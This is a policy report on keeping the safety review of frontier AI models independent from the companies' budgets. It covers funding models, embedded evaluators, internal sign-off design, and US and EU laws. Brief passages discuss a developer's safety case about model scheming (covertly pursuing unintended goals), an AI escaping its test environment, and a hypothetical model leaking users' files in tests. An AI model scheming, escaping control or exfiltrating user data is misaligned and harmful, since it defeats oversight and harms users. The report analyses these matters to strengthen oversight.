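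Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a scheming model would need both to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can and to understand its own situation. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

The reviewers disputed the claim that severe harm requires such skill. They cited two cases in which ordinary checks had let a single bad change through. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike software update crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012, faulty trading software lost Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. The Knight Capital case is weaker evidence, because the loss was less than half the $1 billion that the reviewers used as a threshold for severe harm. Both failures were also accidents, and someone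 who intends harm may have more to hide. Even so, they are good reasons to doubt that only an expert at deception could get a disastrous change approved.

Google DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to set their own threshold. The paper also did not make clear whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A model that could alter Search or Android would need much stronger evidence of safety than one used by a few researchers.

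With about four months of one person's work and no privileged access, the reviewers exposed gaps in the argument. But they did not have Google DeepMind's hazard analysis or its model of how the system worked, if these existed. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. Their independence helped them criticise the argument but did not give them access to what the company knew. They could do the review only because the company had published an unusually clear argument, and another developer could avoid similar criticism by publishing less.

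### Pooled fees

A pooled fee prevents a company from punishing one reviewer by withdrawing funding. An appendix to the paper by Brundage and colleagues suggests several funders other than the company under review. Each has some reason to want an accurate review, but each also has its own conflict of interest.

| Who would pay | Why they might want an accurate review | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
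| Insurers | They pay claims after a disaster | They may exclude AI risks or cap their losses far below the harm |
| A pool run by a regulator | The regulator doesn't sell the model | Politicians may control its budget or want the model themselves |
| Business customers | A failure could damage their operations | They may want the model soon and care less about harm to others |
| An industry-wide levy | No single company can cut a reviewer's pay | The companies may together control the body that spends the money |

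A levy need not be large. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise about $67 million a year from Anthropic alone, based on its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute, one of the largest evaluators, receives £66 million a year.

The main difficulty is that whoever controls the pool becomes the reviewer's new client. A levy board dominated by AI executives might prefer quick, inexpensive reviews, and a minister could cut a public pool after an embarrassing report. Fixing the rate for several years and giving most board seats to people outside the industry would reduce this risk. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. They cite the Gujarat study as one of the few exceptions and urge progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

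### Assigned evaluators

Assignment is meant to stop a company from choosing a lenient reviewer, and it could work with a pool or with fixed fees that each developer pays. An AI developer could reasonably object that the software might pick someone who doesn't understand its systems or can't keep its secrets. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. If a thief stole an advanced model's weights through a careless reviewer, the theft could do more harm than the review prevented.

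An assigning body could meet much of this objection by drawing only from accredited evaluators with suitable expertise and security. The developer could reject one for a stated conflict of interest, but couldn't pick the replacement. Assignments could also last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as is the case in AI. The shortage of evaluators remains a problem, because the developer has a good idea of who will come when only two organisations qualify.

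Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from 2026, would only partly protect a reviewer's independence. It would require each developer of the most powerful models to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and ensure that they had funding and enough access. Publication would make it harder to hide a bad review. But in the summary of the proposals, the developer still engages the evaluator, so it could choose the most lenient one that qualifies. Anthropic would also be subject to the rule, so it has an interest in keeping that choice.

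### Cooling-off periods

A reviewer may also hope to work for the company later. METR's founder described the high salaries at AI companies as an obstacle to METR's recruiting. An evaluator who expects to apply for a job at a developer has a reason to be agreeable, even if a central pool pays for the review. Cooling-off periods address this by making people wait before moving between a company and its reviewer, in either direction.

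Excluding recent employees from a review is a serious loss in a small field, because they often know best where the developer's weaknesses are. Brundage and colleagues propose letting them work on a narrow technical part of the review while someone else leads it and signs the conclusions. Lead reviewers also should not directly own shares in the company under review, but former employees may be unable to sell shares in a private company quickly.

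### An overseer of auditors

An overseer raises $d$, the chance that someone detects a false pass. Brundage and colleagues want an AI equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after Enron to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The AI body would set standards, penalise serious violations and withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. It could also ask a second evaluator to repeat a sample of reviews with the same access, as the colleges did in Gujarat. In the example, an overseer that caught a quarter of false passes would remove the financial incentive to give them, even if companies still chose their reviewers.

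However, more than twenty years after Congress set up the accounting board, its inspectors keep finding careless and overly procedural audits, and auditors still depend on their clients. An AI overseer could also end up only checking procedures, using standards that lag years behind the models. Repeating whole reviews would guard against this better than inspecting paperwork, because the second team might find a danger that isn't on any checklist. Until a government creates an overseer, AI companies, insurers or philanthropists could pay for independent comparisons of evaluators' work.

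### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's. This helps with the problem that the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case faced, because someone in the building can ask which teams use a model and see whether executives read the safety case. Deadlines are also less of an obstacle, because the evaluator can follow a model during training instead of first seeing it two weeks before launch. Brundage and colleagues suggest that reviewers could work at the company's offices or on devices it monitors, which would protect the company's secrets but also let it see what the reviewers are examining.

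Evaluators who work alongside developers every day may come to think like them. Some psychologists have argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. The Gujarat auditors became much more accurate when their incentives changed, which is evidence against the strongest form of that claim. But they spent only about three days a year at each plant, while an embedded evaluator might spend three hundred days a year with the developers.

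An outside organisation could limit the problem by paying the evaluators itself, rotating them every year or two, and having a colleague who has never worked at the company review their conclusions. It would also need a contract that prevents the company from removing an evaluator over an unwelcome finding. If the company can end the placement at will, the evaluator has as much to lose from an honest report as the reviewer with the $10 million client.

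## How can sign-off be separated from the budget inside a company?

A company can separate a safety sign-off from its budget by giving reviewers money, computing time and job security that the launch team doesn't control, and by requiring every override to be signed and shown to the board. The chief executive can still make the final decision. Banks, NASA and drug companies use parts of this design, and some AI developers have adopted a few of them. This protects the reviewers from financial pressure, but the executives and directors who make the final decision still face it.

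### The parts of a protected sign-off

| Part | Pressure it blocks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-fenced budget | The budget holder withholds staff, money or computing time | Somebody still sets next year's amount |
| Minimum review period | An announced launch date squeezes the tests | Developers start the clock with an unfinished model |
| No release without a recorded decision | The company treats silence or missing evidence as approval | The company calls a new model a minor update |
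| Reporting to the board | A manager softens or stops a finding | Directors don't understand the finding |
| Pay that doesn't depend on launches | A reviewer loses a bonus by objecting | The reviewer's shares lose value if a launch is late |
| Protection from dismissal | An executive replaces a reviewer who objects | A reorganisation abolishes the job |
| Written, signed overrides that the board sees | An executive goes ahead without taking responsibility | The board agrees with the executive every time |

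A company needs most of these parts together. A team can do little with a 30-day review if it has no processors to run its tests. Even with enough processors, a reviewer may keep quiet if the head of product sets her bonus.

The ring-fenced budget should include reserved computing time as well as money. When a company is using all its chips, a reviewer with $5 million to spend may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

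The review period should start only when reviewers have the version the company plans to release and the software tools customers will connect to it. Otherwise developers can hand over an early version, keep changing it, and count those days as review. A large late change should extend the review.

Pay is harder to fix because AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares. A reviewer who delays a launch can therefore lose money even if no bonus depends on the launch. A company could pay reviewers only in cash, but it would then struggle to hire people who could earn far more on another team. It could instead give reviewers shares they can't sell for several years. The date of one launch would then matter less to them than whether the company avoided a disaster.

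An override record should contain the objection in the reviewer's own words, the executive's reasons, and the name of the person who accepts the risk. The board might see the record a day or two after release if the company can still withdraw the model, but must see it before release if the company plans to publish the weights.

### Risk officers and internal auditors

Many banks have a chief risk officer, an executive who monitors the risks that traders and lenders take but has no sales targets. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, recommended in 2015 that a bank's board approve the officer's appointment and dismissal. A bank can still dismiss the officer, but the committee said it should announce the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its regulator.

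Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, lost his job in 2004 after warning about the bank's sales culture, and a manager with a sales background replaced him. HBOS came close to collapse in 2008. The next year, Moore told a parliamentary committee that the bank had dismissed him for his warnings. HBOS denied this, citing an inquiry by KPMG, which was also its auditor. Most of the bank's later losses came from corporate lending rather than the retail sales Moore had criticised, so keeping him might not have saved it. But under the Basel recommendations, the board and the regulator would have had to consider his removal at the time.

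A company can also leave the post empty. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, the year before it failed.

Some evidence suggests that the reporting line matters. The economists Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found in 2012 that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the financial crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. The reporting line may not have been the cause, because careful banks may be more likely to have their risk officer report to the board.

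Most listed companies organize their risk officers under the Three Lines Model, which Schuett applies to AI developers. The first line is the people who make and sell the product, who remain responsible for managing its risks. The second line is specialists who help, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal auditors, who stay out of daily operations and tell the board whether the other two lines are doing their jobs.

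In an AI company, safety reviewers would usually be in the second line of defense. An internal auditor would check whether the reviewers got the days and computing time they asked for, whether anyone narrowed their test plan, and whether each override had a signed record. The auditor wouldn't retest the model. Schuett also suggests that employees could take concerns to the auditors, who don't answer to senior management.

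Studies in other industries have linked internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but Schuett found no study of its benefits and limits at leading AI developers. The value of internal audit also depends on whether the auditors can recognise a bad safety process. An accountant could see that a test took four days instead of twenty, but might not know whether the difference mattered.

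### Software checks at NASA and monitors in drug trials

NASA has a separate programme in West Virginia that checks the software for its most important missions. NASA headquarters pays for this work through its safety office, so a mission over budget can't save money by dropping the checks. The reviewers examine the parts of the software they judge riskiest and track each problem until the mission team deals with it.

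NASA's centrally funded reviewers can't stop a launch, though. If a mission team rejects a finding, the disagreement goes to managers and to NASA's technical authorities, who report outside the programme. The central budget also has to cover many missions, so the reviewers leave some software unchecked. An AI company that funded its reviewers centrally would likewise have to choose which models to test whenever it had more than the team could handle.

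In clinical trials, the company testing a drug often appoints a data monitoring board, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who review the results while the trial is running. The board knows which patients are getting the drug, but the company normally doesn't. Before the trial begins, the company and the board agree in writing when the board will review the results and what difference between the groups would justify stopping the trial.

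The company usually chooses and pays the board's members, and it can overrule them. It can continue a trial that the board wants to stop, or end one for business reasons when the board sees no problem. But the regulator or an ethics committee can halt the trial too, and a company that had ignored a warning would find it very hard to defend its decision if more patients died.

Monitoring boards exist for cases like Pfizer's 2006 trial of the heart drug torcetrapib. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on the drug, and its chief executive had praised it to investors that week. The trial's board then reported 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib with a standard drug, and 51 among those taking the standard drug alone. The difference exceeded a limit set in advance. Pfizer stopped the trial and abandoned the drug within a day or so.

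One case can't show how often sponsors comply, and Pfizer had strong legal reasons to do so. But the board had two advantages that AI reviewers usually lack. Pfizer could not dispute the threshold after seeing the result, and it could not prepare a response while the evidence was building up.

An AI company could copy some of this by letting reviewers keep a set of tests that the developers have never seen, and by writing down the passing score before anyone runs them. Developers then couldn't train a model to pass those tests. Counting deaths would be harder to copy, since reviewers often disagree about whether an AI system's behaviour in a test was dangerous.

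### What AI developers have put in writing

Stelling and colleagues, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria in four areas, one of which was governance. The median governance score was 20%. A developer that adopted the best existing practice on each governance criterion would have scored 75%, the highest such figure in the four areas. Most of what a typical framework lacks on governance is therefore already in other companies' frameworks.

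The median score was 0% both for having an executive risk officer and for having a risk committee of managers. Seven of the twelve developers, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit. Only G42, an Abu Dhabi company, had a formal management committee for AI risk, which included its head of technology risk and its general counsel. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

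OpenAI scored 90% for having a standing advisory group but only 50% for that group's power to challenge management. Anthropic and G42 scored 90% for protecting people who speak up, while eight of the twelve companies scored 25% or less, and most of those eight scored 10% or less.

These scores rate only what companies have written down. Google DeepMind got 12% for governance. Version 2.0 of its framework named three internal councils that might review a decision, but version 3.0 mentions only an "appropriate governance function". The councils may still meet, but an outsider can no longer tell whether the company has bypassed one.

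The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 49%, the highest of the twelve, was for a May 2025 policy that the company has since rewritten. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and is weaker in some ways and stronger in others. Executives used to send their decision to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of the directors, before deployment. They now have to share it promptly after approving a risk report.

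In April, Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve or reject the company's choice of reviewer. The reviewers can publish any concerns that don't reveal confidential information. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contained a promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, April 2025 framework | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
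|---|---|---|---|
| **Who assesses the risk?** | Internal experts, with comments from other staff | Staff and the Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "governance function" reviews the safety case |
| **Who decides?** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designee | The same unnamed body |
| **What does the board do?** | Receives the decision; must approve it in some cases | Can review and reverse the decision | The framework doesn't name a role for it |

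Among the three companies, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest to a chief risk officer. Anthropic promised to appoint one in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The officer approves decisions about models, monitors whether the work has enough resources, and reviews major contracts to see that they fit the policy. A budget holder who underfunded the review would therefore be interfering with another executive's written duties.

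The policy gives the final decision to the chief executive and the officer together but has no rule for a disagreement between them. It also doesn't require the board to approve appointing or removing the officer, a safeguard the Basel Committee recommends for banks. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. A co-founder is harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee, but he also holds very valuable shares in the company.

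Anthropic's board and the Trust must explicitly approve a risk report if a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that the company's models add little to the danger that competitors' models already pose. The extra approval makes sense because this argument can justify releasing a model that the company itself considers dangerous. But the executives write the report, so they are the first to judge how large a role the argument plays. If they conclude that the model is safe enough in its own right, the company only has to tell the board and the Trust.

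The timing of the reports leaves another gap. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months rather than with each release. It promises a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Requiring a sign-off decision before every release would leave less to that judgement.

Anthropic's staff can also report a breach of the policy anonymously, to more than one person, and the company promises in the policy to protect them from retaliation. A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted risk reports, which makes it harder for two executives to approve something their colleagues would find indefensible.

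### How much computing power goes to safety?

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team.

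The promise set no yearly amount. OpenAI may have intended to provide most of the computing time in the later years, so an outsider couldn't say when it had broken the promise. The team also had no way to claim the processors if somebody else was using them.

OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had in 2023, so even if it had kept the promise, that amount would have become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If a company's computing power doubles every year, it has eight times as much after three years, and 20% of the original amount is 2.5% of the new total.

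Companies published more figures in 2026, but these measure different things.

| Figure | Share of what? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% pledge | Computing power the company had secured by July 2023 | Over four years |
| OpenAI's monitoring, about 20% | Extra computing on top of the work it monitors | From August 2026 |
| Anthropic's safety work, about 6% | Computing for AI research and development | 13–20 July 2026 |

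With a 20% overhead, monitoring takes 20 of every 120 units, or about 17% of the total for the work it covers. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the company's work is monitored. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the 6% is Anthropic's own estimate for one week and leaves out the computing that serves customers. So the figures don't show that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety as Anthropic.

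Even the Anthropic figure is reported inconsistently. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* gives a range of 6% to 12% for safety monitoring, but EconoTimes attributes the 12% to research that AI systems carried out themselves, so Scripps may have combined two separate estimates.

Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and development, a share invented here for illustration, 6% of that half would be about $300 million a quarter. That would pay for a lot of testing, but safety work also includes research unrelated to the next release. The published figures don't show how much computing time the reviewers of a particular model requested and received.

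The company's prospectus is no more specific. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, which relays a Reuters report, Anthropic told investors that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety, but gave no figure for safety. It also said that new models drive customers' usage, and so its revenue. A safety team without a fixed share of the budget therefore has to compete for money with products that have sales forecasts.

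Anthropic publishes goals for its safety work, partly to make sure that the work gets resources, but publishing a goal doesn't reserve resources for it. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) moved the target date for the first phase of some ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September, because it wanted to use the resources for another goal on its safety roadmap. The company argued that the second goal would do more for safety, and it may have been right. A rigid budget for each project would have prevented this change, but a ring-fenced budget for safety work as a whole would have allowed it while stopping the same resources from going to a product.

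*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of a developer that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes AI models more capable. For the fixed shares tested, committing one to safety research before knowing how well that research works had little downside, unless it also made AI models more capable. This result addresses some executives' worry that fixing a share in advance is wasteful because nobody knows yet how much safety research will achieve.

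Gan's model also compares taking the extra computing power from customers with taking it from capability research. Only taking it from research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare. In one version, moving customers' computing power to safety early cut the probability of a catastrophe from 25% to 14%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how well safety research works, so they aren't a forecast. The result about committing early is more useful here, although it concerns research and not the review of a finished model.

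Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly disclose how they allocate computing power, and that outside evaluators embedded in the company monitor the figures. With a small addition, the evaluators could also record how much time reviewers requested for each model and how much they received, which would measure pressure on the sign-off much better than the computing figures do.

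### A payment due at launch

An invented case can show what the protections change. A customer will pay a developer $200 million to release a new model by the end of a 30-day review, less $20 million for each month of delay. The review team costs $2 million a month. On day 20, the reviewers find that the model sent a user's private files to an outside website in 9 of 600 test runs. They object to the release and ask for 60 more days.

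Under an ordinary budget, the head of product pays for the review. On day 21 she tells the reviewers she has no money for more tests until the customer pays. She moves four of the ten reviewers to another model that also has a deadline, and asks the other six whether they can prove the leaks would happen in normal use. They can't prove it in nine days. On day 29 the lead reviewer signs a form saying the team found no conclusive evidence of unacceptable risk and recommends monitoring the model after release.

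The company releases the model on day 30 and gets its $200 million. The file contains a sign-off and no objection or override. Nobody told the reviewers to change their minds, and the head of product can truthfully say she followed their advice.

Now suppose the company had set aside $24 million at the start of the year, enough for twelve months of reviews, and had reserved processors for them. Only the board's risk committee could reduce the reserve. A release would need a recorded decision. Only the chief executive could overrule an objection, and would have to do so in a signed statement that the board must discuss before the release.

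On day 20 the lead reviewer files the objection. The extra 60 days will cost $4 million, which leaves $20 million in the reserve, so the team can continue without the customer's money. The head of product can't reassign the reviewers. If nobody acts by day 30, the model stays where it is.

The chief executive still wants to release it, because the delay will cost the company $40 million in deductions on top of the $4 million for the review. She takes her written reasons to the board, with the objection attached. The directors ask what the extra tests would achieve, and the reviewers' best guess is that they would lower the probability of a leak causing $5 billion in harm by one percentage point. As in the earlier example of a delayed launch, the company would bear 10% of the harm, so the tests are worth $50 million to society but only $5 million to the company.

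A board that counted only the company's own money would allow the override, since $44 million is far more than $5 million. The company would then release the model on day 30, as it did under the ordinary budget. The reserve protects the reviewers' work and honesty, but it doesn't reduce the cost of waiting.

The override leaves a record, which changes the incentives somewhat. If the model later leaks people's files, lawyers for those people can use the record to show that the chief executive and the board knew about the problem. Directors who expect this will see more of the harm to others as a risk to themselves. But the company's lawyers could also start advising reviewers not to put objections in writing. That is one reason to require a recorded decision before every release.

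A change to the contract would do more. If the customer had agreed not to deduct anything for a delay caused by a reviewer's objection, waiting would cost the company only the $4 million for the review and save it $5 million in expected losses, so even a selfish board would wait. The customer would probably want a lower price in return, and might worry that the developer would invent objections whenever it was running late. An outside evaluator could confirm that an objection was real. An officer who reviews major contracts, as Anthropic's does, would be in a good position to ask for the clause before anyone signs.

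### Where the design could fail

Many software companies release something every week, so they can't review each change for 30 days. A company could reserve the full review for new models and for large increases in what an existing model can do or reach, and review small changes in a day or two. The reviewers would need to decide which kind of review a release gets, because a product team in a hurry will tend to see its new model as a small change.

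Reviewers with secure jobs and a reserve might also object too often, since the delay doesn't hurt them. The board can require each objection to include an end date and the test result that would lead the reviewer to withdraw it, much as a drug trial's monitors agree on their limits in advance. It can also compare old objections with what happened after release. If ten overrides in a row caused no harm, the reviewers' standards may be too strict, although ten harmless releases are very weak evidence against a one-in-a-hundred risk of disaster.

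A separate budget can cut reviewers off from the engineers who know the model best, but a company can pay reviewers from that budget and still have them work alongside the engineers. In the three lines scheme, the specialists who review the product can sit beside the developers every day, while the internal auditors keep their distance and check that the specialists haven't become too accommodating. Small developers may not have enough qualified people for both jobs, but they could share an auditor with other companies or hire one from outside.

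The design is weakest when the board itself needs the money. Suppose the developer in the invented case spends $150 million a month and has $160 million in the bank. A 60-day delay would bankrupt it, and the $24 million set aside for reviews would cover less than five days of spending. The directors might fully believe the reviewers' objection and still vote for the release because the alternative would be to dismiss all the staff.

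Directors who own no shares might find it easier to refuse, but they couldn't pay the staff either. The company would have had to deal with the problem months earlier, when it planned its spending and agreed to the launch date. A board could approve only launch dates that the company could afford to miss by two or three months. This developer would then need to hold between $300 million and $450 million in cash, which investors may be unwilling to leave idle while competitors spend theirs on chips.

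## Can a law, a regulator or an employee stop a release?

The European Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous AI model, and can fine it for refusing. The American laws written for frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, give no authority a similar power. They mainly require developers to publish safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents. Some also protect employees who report a danger. In the second half of 2026, politicians and AI companies proposed much stronger powers, but none had become law by early December.

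| Law | Main requirement | Who it covers | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Mainly developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports due in 72 hours | Large developers, defined in a similar way | January 2027 |
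| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | Large developers | Audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The state approves organisations that can assess AI systems | Organisations that apply | State must publish its criteria by 1 May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors register and meet standards of independence | AI auditors | State must set up the register by 1 December 2027 |
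| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents | Developers that supply the EU with models trained on more than 10²⁵ calculations | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

### Promises that become legal duties

SB 53 lets a company decide most of what goes into its safety framework but requires the company to follow it. If a large developer promises to have outsiders test each new model and then skips the tests to meet a launch date, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, explains that companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions but collects evidence about whether the precautions work.

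SB 53 lets a company weaken its promises if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, but it did not require the company to keep that commitment. It also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because they can't be penalised for failing to do something they never promised.

State fines are small compared with the cost of delaying a release. In the earlier example of a delayed launch, another round of testing cost the sponsor $100 million. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, and New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer much more, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, with revenue of about $67 billion a year, the maximum would be about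 $2 billion, so even a 5% chance of the full fine would have an expected cost of about $100 million, as much as the delay.

Two earlier American bills would have gone further. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the first version of the RAISE Act, but removed it in amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul.

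### Audits and the reviewer's budget

Illinois requires an audit, whereas California's two laws of September 2026 regulate potential auditors without requiring developers to hire them. CIO Dive explains that SB 813 lets the state approve "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors with standards for their independence. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom set the deadlines for both laws and asked officials whether the state should also require the largest developers to have verifiers on site.

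None of these laws stops the company under review from choosing its own auditor. Independence standards can exclude an auditor who owns shares in the company, but the company can still hire the most lenient auditor who qualifies. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

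The EU comes closest to regulating the reviewer's budget. Developers can sign its voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to give the people responsible for managing severe risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. They also promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched in good time and found nobody suitable.

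The code doesn't specify how much is enough, so the budget holder still makes the first estimate. But a reviewer given two weeks and too few processors can cite a written commitment, and the Commission can ask the company how it met that commitment. The exception for developers that can't find an evaluator also matters more while there are so few evaluators.

### What the European Commission can do

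The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a developer and test a model itself or through appointed experts. If it finds serious evidence of a large-scale risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also have the model restricted or taken off the market.

The Commission can use this power to overrule a company, but usually will do so only after a release. Developers don't need its approval to launch a model, and signatories of the code can send their safety report on the day of the launch. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026. It also can't stop a company from training a model in California and using it there, where an AI that escapes its test environment would first cause trouble.

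### What an employee may report, and to whom

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of serious safety incidents, which includes most internal safety reviewers. They may report that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

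Employees may report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and tell officers and directors about such reports at least once a quarter, so a director might first hear about a warning two months after the launch it concerned.

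The company may not punish the employee for reporting or use a contract to prevent the report. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal or demotion, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. That rule is valuable because the company, which has the records, must explain what happened.

Being overruled on safety doesn't automatically give an employee grounds for a legally protected report. Suppose a reviewer at OpenAI asks for three more weeks to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the chief executive releases it without waiting. OpenAI's framework lets leadership proceed without its safety panel's agreement, so overruling the reviewer might not break any promise. The reviewer can still make a protected report if the evidence so far suggests a catastrophic danger, even though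 the company has broken no law. But if the tests had barely begun, she may have too little evidence, so the decision to release early would also have weakened her legal protection.

SB 53 doesn't protect people who talk to the press. Daniel Kokotajlo, who revealed Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, had already left OpenAI and spoke to a newspaper. Either fact would probably have excluded him from the law's protection. The law also omits contractors. The bill included them in July 2025, according to a committee analysis for the California Legislature (2025), but the legislature's September analysis mentions only employees. The law would therefore not protect an embedded evaluator employed by an outside organisation.

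New York's general whistleblower law is broader. It protects contractors and former employees, and it covers warnings about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. The danger doesn't have to be catastrophic, so the law could protect someone who warned that a chatbot was encouraging teenagers to harm themselves.

EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They too protect contractors and former staff, and they allow someone to go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The report must concern a breach of EU law, but the AI Act requires developers to reduce large-scale risks, so a release that ignored good safety advice might be a breach.

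None of these protections lets an employee hold up a launch. Under SB 53, a report can lead to an investigation and a penalty, but the attorney general can't use the law to forbid the release. (OpenAI's separate promises to two attorneys general bind only OpenAI.) Reporting is more likely to work indirectly, because executives may be slower to overrule a reviewer if they know she can safely go to the attorney general.

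### A voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These resemble parts of the protected sign-off described earlier, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A reviewer inside one of the companies may still be able to use it by asking why the chief executive has ignored something he signed at the White House, but this helps only if he wants to avoid embarrassment.

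### Who would be able to say no?

The 2026 proposals differ most on what happens when a model fails an outside review. In June OpenAI proposed that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, should evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Eight days later Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse a release, but only over risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse.

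The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July, is closer to an audit law. It would require safety plans, incident reports and independent audits, with stricter duties for bigger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The government would license competing verifiers and could revoke a verifier's licence for poor work. Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix a known weakness early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

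In September the bill was still in committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. The bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Khan's warning about OpenAI's plan applies here too. If Congress cancels the state laws before a federal system is ready, there could be a period with no working rules. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes a separate federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require some developers to be able to shut their systems down.

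California published its own proposals in mid-November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards, require independent checks during training and after release, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also limit how far companies use AI to develop more powerful AI. Licensed evaluators would give the state their unredacted findings. CalMatters reports that the state might assign evaluators itself and would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Companies would still pay for the evaluations, and a surcharge on the fees would fund public computing power.

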